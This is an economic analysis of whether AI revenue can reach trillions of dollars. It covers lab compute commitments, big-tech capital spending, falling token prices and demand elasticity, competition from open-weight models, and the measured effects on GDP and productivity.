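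Anthropic's current sales would cover the first year's bill but little else. After that, its commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so revenue has to grow by almost half to match them. That is a fairly cautious bet for a company that has been growing tenfold a year. At Amodei's prices, $117 billion a year buys 8 to 12 gigawatts, which would support perhaps $160 billion to $230 billion of revenue at today's rate of $20 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic would have to order much more computing power, or earn much more per gigawatt, to take a large share of a market worth trillions.

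### Who is paying for construction

Most of the money so far has come from five large American technology companies, which build data centres for their own use and to rent to the labs. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' capital expenditure from company filings and forecasts.

| Capital expenditure, in billions of dollars | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
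|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

None of the companies had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from signed contracts and similar evidence. The totals also include warehouses and offices. About three quarters of the 2026 spending is for AI, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026). By October, Amazon had raised its 2026 spending plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to as much as $205 billion, as Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

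These companies used to pay for construction out of their profits, but they are now running out of spare cash. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their capital expenditure. They have to borrow the difference or draw on savings.

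Dylan Patel projects about $11 trillion of capital expenditure across the industry from 2024 to 2029, with $6 trillion coming from companies' cash and $5 trillion from debt. This fits his forecast for gigawatts. Building the 240 to 250 gigawatts he expects from 2026 to 2029 would cost $10 trillion to $12 trillion at $40 billion to $50 billion each. (That is the one-off price of construction, whereas Amodei's $10 billion to $15 billion is what a gigawatt costs each year.)

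In a July market note, Apollo (2026) cites a much smaller McKinsey projection of $5.6 trillion in spending between 2026 and 2030. At the assumed $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for only about 112 gigawatts. Apollo argues that profits and share sales couldn't cover even this amount, and that only the market for highly rated debt is large enough. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it arranges such debt, but the companies' cash flows also support it.

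CoreWeave pays 7 percent interest on most of its debt, which is backed by contracts with highly rated customers. Buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 or 16 percent, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). On $10 billion of borrowing, the difference comes to at least $800 million a year. Investors seem willing to lend against a strong customer's promise to pay, but much less willing to rely on demand for AI in general. If they became as cautious about lending to larger companies, a lack of financing could hold back construction before any shortage of chips did.

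### Revenue needed and revenue expected

According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), AI investment pays off only if yearly AI revenue is at least C/L + O + rK, where C is capital expenditure, L is the number of years the equipment lasts, O is the yearly running cost, K is the capital invested and r is the return investors require. If a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $50 billion to build and $2 billion a year to run, and investors require 10 percent, first-year revenue has to be at least $17 billion (10 + 2 + 5) for equipment that lasts five years, or $13.25 billion for equipment that lasts eight.

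An estimate of the revenue investors need doesn't predict what customers will pay. The amount needed also changes with companies' building plans. If sales disappoint, they can cancel data centres they haven't started and will need less revenue, and if sales boom, they will build more and need more. Amodei is forecasting trillions in revenue, so an estimate that the industry needs about that much doesn't support his forecast.

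The best-known estimate of this kind is the consulting firm Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025). Bain calculated that AI companies would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for the computing power customers would want, and would fall $800 billion short. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Face $800 Billion Funding Shortfall, Says Bain Report*, the gap would remain even if American companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and spent their savings from AI on more AI.

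Bain thought the industry could find $1.2 trillion of the $2 trillion in yearly revenue it would need, which is more than most banks and analysts have forecast. News reports focused on the $800 billion shortfall and treated it as bad news for AI. Bain assumed that building data centres would take $500 billion a year, but the AI share of the five companies' spending in 2026 is already about $570 billion. At the same ratio, that would require about $2.3 trillion of yearly revenue.

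Apollo's estimate has moved in the same direction. In March, Apollo (2026) wrote that revenue had to reach $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion by 2030. By November, its head of thematic investing, Robert Bittencourt, had moved the deadline for the same amount to the end of 2028. According to Pringle, Bittencourt reasons that a gigawatt costs about $7 billion a year, including wear on its equipment, but must bring in $20 billion a year because the cloud company, the lab and the maker of the final product each need a profit. He multiplied that by 100 gigawatts to get $2 trillion.

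Bittencourt's $7 billion looks low. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion to build, paying for it at $7 billion a year would take more than seven years even if electricity were free, and the chips may not stay useful that long. With Amodei's cost of $10 billion to $15 billion and the same markups, the requirement would be $29 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt.

Bittencourt considers the revenue achievable because sales would have to grow 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year for two years. But those rates imply a starting point of almost $300 billion, well above the roughly $200 billion that Exponential View estimated for August. Starting from $200 billion, sales would have to grow 2.7- to 3.2-fold each year. Pringle also cites a forecast by the bank UBS of more than $3.1 trillion in AI revenue by 2030. UBS assumes growth of 30 percent a year over six years, which implies revenue of about $640 billion in 2024.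 UBS must therefore define AI revenue much more broadly than money paid for models and services.

Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, published a gloomier view on 30 November. *AI放缓将冲击股债？*, an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), reports that he expects American AI revenue to pass $200 billion in 2026, barely enough to cover costs and the returns that investors require. By 2030 he thinks the industry will need nearly $780 billion but earn only $660 billion. He expects this shortfall because businesses take time to work AI into their operations, competition keeps prices down, and chips quickly become obsolete.

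| Estimate | Revenue needed | Revenue expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bain, worldwide, 2030 | $2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Bittencourt, worldwide, end of 2028 | $1.5–2 trillion | No forecast, but calls it achievable |
| Zandi, United States, 2030 | $780 billion | $660 billion |

Zandi's gap of $120 billion depends on a small difference in growth. If revenue grows about 35 percent a year from $200 billion in 2026, it reaches $660 billion in 2030. At about 41 percent, it reaches $780 billion. Forecasts of AI sales have missed by far more than that in a single year. Zandi also projects that the gap will close by the mid-2030s, with revenue of $1.4 trillion in 2036 against a requirement of about $1.2 trillion. Investors would suffer in the meantime, earning around 4 percent in 2030, about what they could get from government bonds without the risk. He thinks a meaningful fall in AI share prices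 is possible. Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, replied that investors are already too worried about a halt in construction.

Zandi's revenue forecast of $660 billion matters more for Amodei's prediction than Zandi's gap does. Even if the forecast covers only American sales, the rest of the world would have to buy about twice as much as America for the total to reach $2 trillion.

### The productivity gain that the spending implies

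Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan Wachter approached the spending from the other side. They asked how much more productive AI capital must have become for the five companies' investment to make sense. Wachter and Wachter get their answer in four steps:

1. In 2022, before the boom, the companies spent $155 billion. Assume this just replaced equipment that had worn out, and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. The companies then owned 155 / 0.25, or $620 billion of AI capital.
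2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090, or $2,452 billion.
3. Suppose they want to multiply their capital by *m*. In the first year they replace what wore out and expand to the new level, and in the next three they replace a quarter of the larger stock each year. Total spending is 620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 0.75*m*), or 620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75).
4. Setting this equal to 2,452 gives *m* = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75, which is about 2.69.

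In their model, companies keep adding capital until another dollar of it earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. If productivity rises 2.69-fold, they stop once capital has also risen 2.69-fold. The companies' spending therefore makes sense if AI capital has become about 2.7 times as productive. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter stressed that the figure applies to AI capital, not the whole economy, and said the companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly as much.

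In the model, the AI sector's yearly output rises from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion. That increase of almost $1.5 trillion is close to the low end of what Apollo says the industry needs. The two figures measure different things, since the model's AI sector includes older business such as ordinary cloud computing, but it is reassuring that such different methods give roughly similar figures.

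The result isn't very sensitive to the estimate for 2027. If spending that year only matched the $755 billion of 2026, the required gain would still be 2.4-fold. The 2022 starting figure is less reliable. Part of that year's $155 billion went on things like Amazon's warehouses, so the companies had less AI capital than the calculation assumes, and the required gain should be larger. But if the companies are already building for breakthroughs they expect after 2027, today's AI doesn't have to justify all of the spending, and the gain should be smaller.

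Wachter and Wachter infer what the managers must believe, but managers can be wrong. They may be building too much because each expects to win the same customers. Calculated separately for each company, the required productivity gain ranges from twofold at Amazon to sixfold at Oracle. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that it is not unusual for one listed company to become three times as productive, but it would be for so many large ones to do so together. She still expects the gain, though it could come by 2028 or not until 2034.

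She compared the boom with the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, when companies laid far more than they could sell at the time. Those cables are in full use today. Buying AI chips too early would be worse, because she herself assumes they last about four years, and a customer who arrives in 2034 can't use a chip that wore out in 2031.

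## Falling prices, competition and who keeps the money

AI revenue is the price of AI multiplied by the amount customers use. AI could become useful almost everywhere and still earn little if it became cheap enough. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A lower price per token therefore reduces its revenue unless customers use enough additional tokens to make up the difference.

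### How fast prices are falling

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy almost any model and switch easily. They found that the price of AI with the same ability, speed and other features fell by 71 percent a year between early 2024 and October 2026.

Developers usually lower prices by releasing new models that offer more for the money, and seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*.

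Some measures show prices falling much faster. Epoch AI earlier found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The 71 percent fall that Zhang and colleagues found is about 3.4-fold, but they gave more weight to the models people used most, so their figure is a better guide to revenue.

The average price customers paid per token on OpenRouter fell far less, by 17 percent a year, because they kept moving to better models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) had found it roughly flat in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. In a later version of their study, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median ability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

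*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years, while the price of the most expensive models showed no steady fall. Some of that difference comes from how Du defined the top tier. It included only models above a certain price, so a model that became cheap would have dropped out. Still, the finding fits the other evidence that many buyers use falling prices to get better AI for similar money.

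### Whether use grows fast enough

If the price of a task falls by 90 percent, from $10 to $1, a lab has to sell ten times as many tasks to earn the same revenue. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, prices fall that far in a little under two years. Gartner (2026) predicts that the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters will fall by more than 90 percent between 2025 and 2030. If prices fell only that fast, use would have to grow by about 58 percent a year to keep revenue constant. But Gartner's figure is for a model of fixed size, and the price of a given level of ability falls faster because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones.

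The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is *e* and the price falls to a fraction *k* of its old level, use is multiplied by *k*^(−*e*) and revenue by *k*^(1−*e*). A price cut raises revenue only if the elasticity is above 1.

| Elasticity | Use after a 90 percent price cut | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as high | Halved |
| 1.0 | 10 times as high | Unchanged |
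| 1.1 | 12.6 times as high | Up 26 percent |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high |

Published estimates of the price elasticity of demand are close to 1. Demirer and colleagues got a figure just above 1 by comparing different providers' daily prices for the same model. Zhang and colleagues estimated about 0.7 for a typical model, but they doubt that figure. At 0.7, a lab could earn more by raising its price, and a sensible lab would already have done so. Expensive models probably have advantages that the data don't record, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

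Both estimates are for individual models. When a model gets cheaper, some of its new customers come from rivals, so total demand should respond less to falling prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, also found demand inelastic overall, although people used some very cheap models for many more tasks.

Demand responds strongly to price when a lower price makes new uses worthwhile. A company that pays an agent $10 per review to check its riskiest code might have it check all its code at 50 cents per review. Demand responds weakly when AI is already a minor expense. The median firm in Ramp's data pays about $16 per employee a month, and it would hardly change how its staff work if the bill fell to $8. Use also stays limited, whatever the price, if a person has to check every result. But building new products around cheap AI takes time, so demand may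 respond more over several years than these estimates suggest.

Use of AI has grown much faster than its price has fallen. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, more than 13,000 times as many. Over the same period, the price of a given quality of AI fell about 27-fold. OpenRouter was tiny at the start, but the number of tokens Google reports processing across its products grew at least as fast. If the elasticity is anywhere near 1, lower prices can't explain most of this growth. Much of it must have come from new customers and from models that could do new things, particularly coding agents, which use many tokens on a single request.

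A forecast of trillions therefore depends heavily on how quickly buyers upgrade. The two leading labs need their sales to grow about 2.4-fold a year to reach $2 trillion by late 2029. If the average price paid keeps falling by 17 percent a year, use has to grow 2.9-fold a year. If customers decided that today's models were good enough and took the whole 71 percent fall as savings, use would have to grow 8.3-fold a year.

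### Cheaper rivals

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with suitable computers can sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training. More than 20 companies host some of these models, according to Demirer and colleagues, and they compete mainly on price and speed. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that it isn't hard to download the weights of Kimi, a Chinese model, and rent out access for more than the compute costs.

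Open-weight models are also close behind the best models. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, even those small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed by a year or less. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models.

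A weaker model can cost a company more overall even if its price per task is a tenth of a leading model's. Suppose a leading model costs $2 a task and completes 85 percent of a company's coding tasks, while an open-weight rival costs 20 cents and completes 65 percent. Over 100 tasks, the rival would save the company $180 but fail on 20 more of them. The saving is $9 for each extra failure, which pays for only a few minutes of an engineer's time. The cheaper model is the better buy when software can catch the failures and try again.

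Calculations like this may explain why open-weight models don't have most of the market. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured ability but processed less than 30 percent of the tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed 80 percent of the tokens at six times the price. That gives closed models about 96 percent of the spending (80 × 6 = 480, against 20 for open models). Both studies use 2025 data, which predates the latest open-weight models, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

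A lab can charge a high price for a model only while it is ahead. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96 percent in a year. If a lab held back its best models for safety reasons, as some now do, its rivals would have time to catch up, and the lab would probably have to lower its prices.

### How a few sellers can keep prices up

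Amodei expects AI companies to keep healthy margins because there will be few of them. In his February interview with Patel, he pointed out that the few large cloud companies make moderate profits. A newcomer would need perhaps $100 billion and a lot of expertise, and its arrival would lower the profits that attracted it.

He called this a Cournot equilibrium, after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. A firm that expands sells more units but lowers the price of every unit, so each firm stops expanding before the profit disappears.

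Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and a unit costs $20 to make. Three firms would each make 20 units, sell them at $40 and earn a profit of $400. If one firm made 21 units, the price would fall to $39 and its profit to $399, so it has no reason to expand. With four firms the price would be $36, and it would approach the $20 cost only with many firms.

The model fits AI labs fairly well, because they have to order compute a year or two ahead and can't serve more customers than that compute can handle. It would fit less well if they had spare compute, because firms with spare capacity and near-identical products tend to undercut each other. Even two such firms can drive the price down to cost.

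Amodei thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, even in the kinds of programming they are good at. Evidence from sales partly supports him. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, from MIT FutureTech, reports that a new model rarely takes demand from other developers' models. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older ones, and that even firms using several models usually relied on one for more than 90 percent of their AI work.

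Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this by attributing four fifths of a leading model's lost share to newer models from rivals. But OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so rivals can take nearly all the new business while existing customers stay. The median leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than before. If growth slowed, labs would have to win more of their sales from each other and would probably compete harder on price.

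Large customers have the most to gain from switching to a cheaper model. About 11,900 customers supplied 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the past year, according to the research firm Sacra. They spent roughly $2.2 million each on average, enough to make it worth paying engineers to test alternatives.

Patel objected that a lab's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, so Amodei's argument requires labs to keep making better models forever. Amodei replied that high entry costs would protect a few firms even in a mature market. He acknowledged that anyone might be able to enter the industry if AI models could build new models themselves, but he thought the same would then be true of every other industry.

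### Amodei's example and Anthropic's accounts

In Amodei's simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion on a year's compute, uses half of it for inference and earns $150 billion from that half, making a profit of $50 billion. Inference costs $50 billion, so the lab's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) is 67 percent. If a lab spends a share *t* of its compute on training and research and has a gross margin of *m*, its revenue is (1 − *t*)/(1 − *m*) times its compute bill. It makes a profit when *t* is smaller than *m*, as in Amodei's example, where *t* is 50 percent and *m* is 67 percent. If competition cut that lab's prices by a third and customers bought no more than before, revenue would fall to $100 billion and the lab would make no profit.

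Amodei attributed the labs' past losses to the rising cost of training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it brings in $4 billion in revenue and costs $1 billion in inference. That model has made a profit of $2 billion. But if the lab also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, it loses $7 billion for the year. He expects labs to become profitable once training budgets stop growing so fast.

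Anthropic's filing allows a rough test. Sacra calculates that the company's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. The cost figures below follow from those ratios and the profits Rijo reports.

| | Amodei's example, one year | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $150 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
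| Compute and infrastructure | $100 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating costs | None | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating profit | $50 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic earned more per dollar of compute than the hypothetical lab in Amodei's example, but the example leaves out staff, marketing and all other costs besides compute. Those costs equaled 45 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If they were the same share of the hypothetical lab's $150 billion revenue, its $50 billion profit would become a loss of about $18 billion. A growing company can usually spread such costs over more sales, but Anthropic's rose slightly faster than its revenue between the two quarters.

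Gross margins are harder to check, because the ratios don't separate inference from training. Before the filing, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent. That would put the cost of serving customers at $6.5 billion, more than the company spent on all its compute. Either the estimate was too low or it counted other costs, such as payments to sales partners. If 40 percent of the compute went to inference, as Dylan Patel estimates for the labs, the gross margin on compute alone was about 80 percent. At that margin, a lab could put well over half its compute into research and still have money left for other costs.

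Anthropic blamed the weaker third quarter mainly on the $5 billion it spent on short-term compute. If it paid prices like SpaceX's, the same capacity might have cost about $2 billion at normal rents, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $2.4 billion. Amodei had told Patel that a lab makes more profit when it underestimates demand, because customers use compute that would otherwise go to research. Anthropic bought extra compute instead, and much of the profit went to the owners of that compute.

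### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent. He compared productivity growth with profits in American business from 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 7 percent of the gains in the first year, and he assumed that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors copied or improved on the new product. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices.

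Nordhaus counted only profit beyond a normal return on investment, so his estimate doesn't mean that AI companies' revenue will be 2.2 percent of AI's value. Suppose AI companies had $2 trillion in annual sales, of which $1.9 trillion covered costs and a normal return. The remaining $100 billion would be 2.2 percent of about $4.5 trillion in benefits. His result is therefore consistent with trillions in sales, but it is a good reason to doubt that AI companies' owners will keep much of AI's value. GDP would also leave out many of the benefits to users.

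He applied the same reasoning to the internet boom. If the new companies could keep 90 percent of the value they created, their shares might have been worth an extra $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, compared with an extra $410 billion if they kept 7 percent. He suggested that investors had overestimated how much the companies could keep, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

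AI labs may keep even less than the average innovator, because their advantage fades faster. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead over its rivals shrinks by 40 to 50 percent a year, compared with the 20 percent Nordhaus assumed. But Nordhaus's average for what innovators keep covers the whole economy, and drug companies keep much more. Labs can also keep their models' weights secret, and few competitors can afford to train a rival model.

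Dylan Patel believes that users already get most of the value. He gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which he says makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic does from selling them. (Jane Street sponsors Patel's podcast.)

### Chipmakers, cloud providers, labs and application firms

Chipmakers have earned the most so far. By Dubach's count, they were selling about $250 billion of AI hardware a year around the start of 2026, twice what customers were paying for AI itself. Investors and the cloud companies' other businesses covered the difference. Dylan Patel says the labs were losing money on inference a year or so ago but now earn several times what inference costs them.

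Dwarkesh Patel doubted that labs could keep such a large gap. If a gigawatt is worth $50 billion to a lab, whoever owns the gigawatt should charge more rent, and the makers of chips and memory should then raise their prices too. SpaceX built capacity in advance and has already charged labs far more than the usual rent for it. Dylan Patel expects most compute to still rent for less than $20 billion a gigawatt at the end of 2027, because most builders can't borrow without a signed customer. He says memory makers are raising prices quickly and the chip manufacturer TSMC is raising them slowly.

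SpaceX charges at least $25 billion a year per gigawatt of compute, which is more than labs can pay for most of their capacity. Labs earn about $20 billion a year per gigawatt when the compute they use for research is counted, so renting at SpaceX's prices makes sense only for extra capacity that goes mostly to paying customers. If compute stays scarce, its owners can take much of the labs' profit without reducing AI revenue. Higher rents might increase that revenue by forcing labs to charge more.

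Dylan Patel thinks application firms, which build products on top of AI models, have gained very little so far. IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026), written by the head of its business software research, argues that they will gain most in the end. Cisco, which made network equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000, but Amazon and Google later dwarfed it. In cloud computing, applications made up $148 billion of the $312 billion market by 2020. The comparison with Cisco is weakened by the fact that AI labs already sell their own applications, such as Claude Code, whereas Cisco didn't try to replace its customers' products.

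Competition between labs would help application firms by making models cheaper. A firm that charges $100 for its product and pays a lab $60 keeps $40 for its other costs and profit. If the price of the model halves, the firm keeps $70, unless its own competitors force it to pass the saving on. AI revenue includes what customers pay for applications, so if the firm still charged $100, the industry's total would stay the same while the lab's sales fell by half. If the firm had to pass on the whole saving, it would charge $70, and the industry would have to sell 43 percent more to earn as much as before.

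## What AI sales add to GDP, and what the economic data show so far

A dollar of AI revenue can add several dollars to GDP, or nothing. GDP is the sum of every firm's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms. When a firm pays for AI, the lab's sales and the firm's costs rise by the same amount, so the purchase raises GDP only if someone produces more as a result.

Suppose a consulting firm sells $10 million of advice a year and buys $4 million of goods and services from other firms. It then starts paying a lab $1 million a year for AI. In one case, the AI replaces a research agency's $1 million contract, and the firm sells the same amount of advice. In the other, the firm keeps the agency and uses the AI to do $3 million of extra work for clients.

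| Millions of dollars a year | Before AI | AI replaces other spending | AI yields extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Paid to the lab | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paid to other suppliers | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Firm's value added | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Value added by all its suppliers | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total added to GDP | 10 | 10 | 13 |

(The table assumes that all the suppliers are in the same country.)

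In the first case, the lab gains what the agency loses. The total would also stay at $10 million if the AI replaced staff whom the firm had paid $1 million. The firm's value added would fall to $5 million, because value added includes wages but not payments to a lab, and the lab and its suppliers would add the missing $1 million. With either replacement, GDP rises only when the displaced workers produce something elsewhere. In the second case, GDP rises by three times the AI bill if the extra work is new. If the firm took the $3 million of business from a rival, GDP would gain little or nothing.

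The same arithmetic works for the whole world, whose GDP is roughly $120 trillion.

| | $1 trillion of AI revenue | $2 trillion of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with world GDP | 0.8 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Added to GDP if AI only replaces other spending | Nothing | Nothing |
| Added to GDP if each dollar yields three | $3 trillion (2.5 percent) | $6 trillion (5 percent) |
| Extra growth per year, spread over three years | 0 to 0.8 points | 0 to 1.6 points |

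World output normally grows by about 3 percent a year. If half of the $2 trillion in AI sales replaced other spending and the other half produced new output worth three times its cost, growth would be about 0.8 points higher for three years. That would be very good by recent standards but still recognisable as ordinary growth, even though Amodei's forecast had come true. At $10 trillion, ordinary growth is harder to imagine. If each dollar produced three dollars of new output, GDP would gain 25 percent, or almost 8 points of extra growth a year. If each dollar only replaced other spending, AI companies would have received the equivalent of a fifth of the world's wage bill without adding to total output.

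The reverse is possible too. If competition makes AI very cheap, $200 billion of sales could support trillions of dollars of new output.

Some AI sales count directly towards GDP. A household's chatbot subscription is final consumption, and an American lab's sales abroad are American exports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), calculates that once new data centres are running, sales to final users at home and abroad could add about as much to American GDP as building the centres did, assuming that current prices and high rates of use continue. But the labs' biggest customers are companies, and a sale to an American company adds to GDP only through what that company then produces. The estimate is also a poor guide to the effect on world GDP, because one country's exports are another's imports.

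### Why measured GDP can mislead

Investment figures alone overstate what the AI boom adds to American output because they include imported equipment. When a company installs a $100 server with $75 of foreign parts, statisticians record $100 of investment and $75 of imports, and GDP rises by the $25 that Americans produced. The other $75 counts toward the GDP of Taiwan, South Korea and other countries that make the equipment.

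GDP also makes no deduction for equipment that wears out. If companies owned $2 trillion of AI hardware and a quarter of it wore out each year, they would have to spend $500 billion a year to replace it. The part of that spending that went to domestic producers would count towards GDP, even though the companies would have no more hardware than the year before.

Other gaps make AI's benefits look too small. A free chatbot adds nothing directly to consumption, however useful it is, and a paid one adds only its price. If a student pays $20 a month for an AI tutor that she values at $100, GDP includes the $20 but not the other $80, which is her consumer surplus. If the AI replaces a human tutor she paid $200 a month, consumption falls by $180 until she spends the savings on something else, even though she preferred to switch.

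Falling prices cause a similar problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue, as the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. If accountants use AI to prepare the same tax returns at half the price, their revenue halves, and the figures will show their output falling unless the price index captures the whole fall in price.

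Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the consumer surplus from AI. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and fast internet connections. He also recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Krugman made that prediction during a productivity boom that owed a lot to information technology.

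### What building data centres has added

So far AI has affected the American economy mostly through construction and the stock market. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Including the effect of higher AI-related share prices, his estimate is about 0.6 percent. Both figures come from FRB/US, the model the Federal Reserve's staff use to analyse the economy.

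He started with spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them, which is roughly $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP. Some of that spending would have happened anyway, so he counted only the amount above the 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began to grow in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He then ran the model with and without the extra spending.

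Imports explain most of the gap between 1.3 percent and 0.3 percent. Furman assumes 75 percent of the extra spending went abroad, including about 90 percent of the spending on computers but only 10 percent of the spending on construction. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for domestic producers, almost the same as his final estimate. In the model, people who earn money from the boom spend some of it, but the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which discourages other building. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has in fact fallen, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

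The 0.6 percent is also a gain in the level of GDP over more than two years, so it amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Furman warns that this is only one model, and he adds in the notes to his simulations in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because it was estimated from calm periods. However, his import share may be too low, which would make the true effect of construction smaller. Carpinelli and colleagues, using different methods and data from 2025, also found that AI investment contributed much less to growth once they subtracted imports.

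His estimate leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. A new data centre adds the same amount to GDP in the year it is built whether or not customers use it, so the figure is not evidence of how useful AI is.

Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs expects AI investment's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, Lichtenberg reported in October. He thinks AI investment will keep rising, but more slowly relative to GDP. Growth depends on the change in investment. If data centre spending goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it raises that year's growth by up to one percentage point, depending on how much of the spending goes on imports. If it then stays at 2 percent, it adds almost nothing more to growth, even though companies are spending more than ever.

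Furman's model gives similar results. If the extra spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, the effect of construction settles at about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. It reaches 0.7 percent only if spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year.

Goldman also estimates that shareholders who felt richer because of AI added 0.25 percent of GDP in consumer spending over the past year. That is close to the 0.3 percent that Furman attributes to the stock market, and that spending could disappear quickly if share prices fell. Furman calculates that if construction and the stock market gains both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. He finds nothing resembling a recession, though he is unsure whether the model is right about that.

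### What the productivity statistics show

If businesses were getting much more done with AI, output per hour should eventually rise faster. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it grew by 2.4 percent.

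The longer averages are less dramatic.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 percent |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 percent |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 percent |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent |

Productivity growth has clearly improved since the slow 2010s, but only to about its average since the Second World War. The period used to calculate the higher average also starts three years before ChatGPT's release. Federal Reserve staff members Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

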